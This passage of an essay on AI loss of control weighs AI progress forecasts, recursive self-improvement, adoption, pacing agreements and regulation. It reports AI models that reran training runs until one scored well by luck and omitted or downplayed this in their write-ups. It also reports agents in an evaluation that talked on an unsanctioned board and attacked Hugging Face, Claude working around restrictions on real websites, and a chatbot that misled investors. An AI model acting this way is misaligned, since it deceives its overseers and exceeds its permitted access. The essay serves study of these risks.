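Some writers accept a larger loss of influence. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people give up much of their relative wealth, prestige and authority but keep their rights and live alongside AI without violence. Kulveit and colleagues would still count such a future as an enormous loss, even if it were prosperous, if people could no longer direct the world's resources towards ends they chose. The disagreement is partly about values, because this future may fully satisfy someone who wants a long and comfortable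 life but not someone who wants humanity to decide its own future.

Handing over decisions is also much safer if people can take them back. Chin and colleagues list the ability to reset goals as one requirement for control. People who could still replace their AI managers would remain in control even if they could never beat them in a contest. Without that ability, they would depend on the managers' goodwill. They couldn't tell from their standard of living alone whether they could still replace the managers.

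## Whether the trend will continue and whether it could be stopped

All these routes to a loss of control assume that AI keeps improving (premise 1). Nobody tracks AI's strategic skill from month to month, so most arguments about the trend rely on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### A month of work

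METR's tasks are mostly in software, and models succeed less often on the longer ones. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

METR's November 2026 update estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour.

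If the horizon is H hours and doubles every d months, it reaches T hours after

d × log₂(T/H)

months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.63 doublings from 27. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in about 9.5 months, in September 2027. If doubling took seven months, as METR used to estimate, they would need about 18 months. A year of work, about 2,000 hours, would take 22 months at the faster rate and 43 at the slower one.

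So far, doubling times have shortened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of computing budgets. But the essay reported tenfold growth a year, which is also a doubling about every 110 days, so growth had not slowed by November.

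The horizons are less certain than the doubling time. METR's analysis treats the human completion times as exact, although some are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current rate, an error that large would move the projected date for month-long tasks by a little over four months.

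Doublings of AI time horizons may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed that easy range long ago, and nobody knows whether later doublings will be similarly easy or much harder.

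Finding out whether the trend continues will also take a lot of labor. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, more than eight years of one person's work.

### Software and strategy

Even a correct forecast for software would not show whether premise 1 is true. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in these two fields and may be less general than it looks.

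METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The results of some strategic contests are easy to check, though. A program can tell at once whether it has won a game of Stratego or broken into a network, and AI has improved very quickly at both. A diplomat may wait ten years to learn whether a treaty was a good idea. If progress depends on how easily results can be checked, AI should overtake humans first in short contests with a clear winner, and much later in diplomacy or grand strategy.

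AI also appears to perform less well on ordinary work inside the laboratories than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from METR's data with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of requests are impossible, even a perfect worker can't succeed 80 percent of the time. But impossible requests don't easily explain why OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October.

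### Computing power and better algorithms

Developers improve models by using more computing power and by finding algorithms that get more out of it. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' capital spending is set to rise 77 percent, from about $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. Five more such rises would bring the total to about $12.6 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of current world output, so growth in spending has to slow within a few years.

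*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same result a year later with a sixth of the computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

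### AI that improves AI

AI now does part of that research itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. A fully automated version of this loop is often called recursive self-improvement, and is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion.

The strongest evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most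 informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and invented round numbers make the steps easy to follow:

1. Suppose computing power and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while computing power still adds one, algorithms have to add three.
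2. Suppose research output is the square root of labour times experimental computing power. Tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising.

Cotra estimates about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting figure. Under the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times implies 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 times implies 25 times the labour.

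Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame this as whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles how much research it does per month. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third 6.75. The times add up to 48 months, so in this idealised model infinitely many doublings happen within four years. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows.

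A shortage of computing power could turn the explosion into a gradual slowdown. If output grows only with the square root of labour, doubling the labour raises output by a factor of 1.41. If research also gets 1.5 times harder with each doubling, successive doublings take 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings rule out the most severe version of this bottleneck, because progress sped up without faster growth in computing power. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before but "far from inevitable". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

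### A test of independent research

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a model after its main training run. It compared their results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

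GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure is 35 percent on a more generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, did better but still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

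This is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, because AI can speed up a laboratory a great deal while people choose the projects and throw out bad results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes this arrangement. The company says it has built an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that two months later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

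One failed project is also weak evidence about the future. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

### Strong on average, weak in places

Epoch AI found similar unevenness when it tested models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

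AI models also make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 such questions, developed from ones that some model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Most of the errors involved seeing what was in a picture.

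To exploit a gap like this, an opponent must find it and steer the contest towards it before the AI's owner fixes it. The people who beat KataGo managed this because its developers had published the program. A forger who knew that an AI purchasing agent misread certain pictures could exploit this with fake product photographs. If a model tends to stick with its first idea, a rival can also run the same model to see what that idea is likely to be.

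Reliability matters most when an opponent gets many tries. If an AI handles 97 percent of unfamiliar situations correctly, an opponent who can put it in 20 such situations has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.

The time horizon hides this problem because it is the length of task that a model completes only half the time. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon has the same risk of a fatal error in each hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/27), so it would succeed 80 percent of the time on 8.7-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The 23-minute figure is a better guide to how the model would do against an opponent who exploits every mistake.

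People make mistakes under pressure too, and an AI can ask a person for help with tasks it does badly. AI weaknesses also change with each new model, so nobody can plan a defence around them for long.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace of capability growth is the wrong thing to watch. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. They expect AI to require similar changes, which will be especially slow in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

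Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. People can restrict its access, monitor it and install ways to shut it down. They expect competition to encourage this caution in many industries, because a company whose AI causes accidents loses customers and attracts regulators. In their view, much future work will consist of controlling AI.

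Figures for 2026 suggest that ordinary businesses still make limited use of AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

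But average adoption rates are a poor guide to who holds power. People could lose much of their strategic advantage if AI spread through a few armies, intelligence agencies and AI companies, even if most people in other jobs ignored it. AI companies have adopted it very quickly. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Criminal hackers can also adopt AI quickly because they don't need to redesign factories or get approval from regulators.

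People also don't always decide how much control an AI gets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure that better engineering can fix. That may be right, but people's control would then depend on engineering as well as on choice.

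They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at two strategic skills, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. The ties in forecasting contests are consistent with the forecasting prediction. The persuasion prediction looks doubtful, because the chatbot that promoted an inferior index fund misled more people than paid human advisers did, though only in an experiment with small sums.

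Kapoor has not changed his position since. Responding to METR's update in November 2026, he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

### Competition and agreement

AI improves because companies keep paying people and using machines to improve it, so they could stop. Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress to end very badly, stresses that the laboratories could choose to halt and that others could force them to.

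Competition makes the trend difficult to stop. If a company leads its rivals by six months and pauses alone for a year, it ends up six months behind, and the technology arrives almost as soon as it would have without the pause. Each company may therefore prefer a general slowdown to a race, but still prefer racing to pausing alone.

An agreement to limit AI development could stop the trend if the parties can detect cheating. Suppose a company gains 10 units by secretly breaking a limit and loses 40 if anyone finds out. If the probability of detection is p, the company gains on average from cheating when 10(1 − p) is greater than 40p, or when p is below 20 percent. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, provided the penalty is large compared with the gain. The penalty would have to be enormous if a company believed that winning the AI race would bring a decisive strategic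 advantage.

The parties also need something to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to build a much better agent without crossing the limit.

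Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety research. Companies would then have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capability research than too little. Their definition is a draft, and no company has agreed to be bound by it.

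In the United States, AI companies face legal risk even for talking about a slowdown. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks.

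### What governments and laboratories have done

Several laws now apply to the most advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the American state laws, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the audits in Illinois, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) covers the European changes.

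| Law | Applies from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the above, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | December 2026 | No AI systems for making fake nude images |
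| EU rules for high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk management, human oversight and other duties |

None of these laws limits how capable an AI may become. The state laws mainly require disclosure, and the European ban covers one use. The postponed European rules come closest to limiting autonomy, since they will require people to be able to oversee and override AI in areas such as hiring and credit.

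Disclosure can still help slow AI later, because it raises the chance of detecting a broken promise. But the laws may miss some of the systems that matter. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. If Kaplan counts operations in the same way, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. A fixed threshold also misses more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model trained just under the threshold in two years could match one that would need 36 times as much computing power to train today.

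Stronger American AI legislation became much more likely after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. It would still need President Trump's signature.

AI laboratories have promised more than the law requires, but their promises usually depend on conditions that they judge themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed safety commitments that Open Philanthropy describes as conditional on thresholds. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In November 2026, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month.

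Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* commits the company to more openness. The company reports how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, but none of these steps limits what it may build.

Anthropic restricted its models' autonomy in October 2026 by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It had found that Claude sometimes took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.
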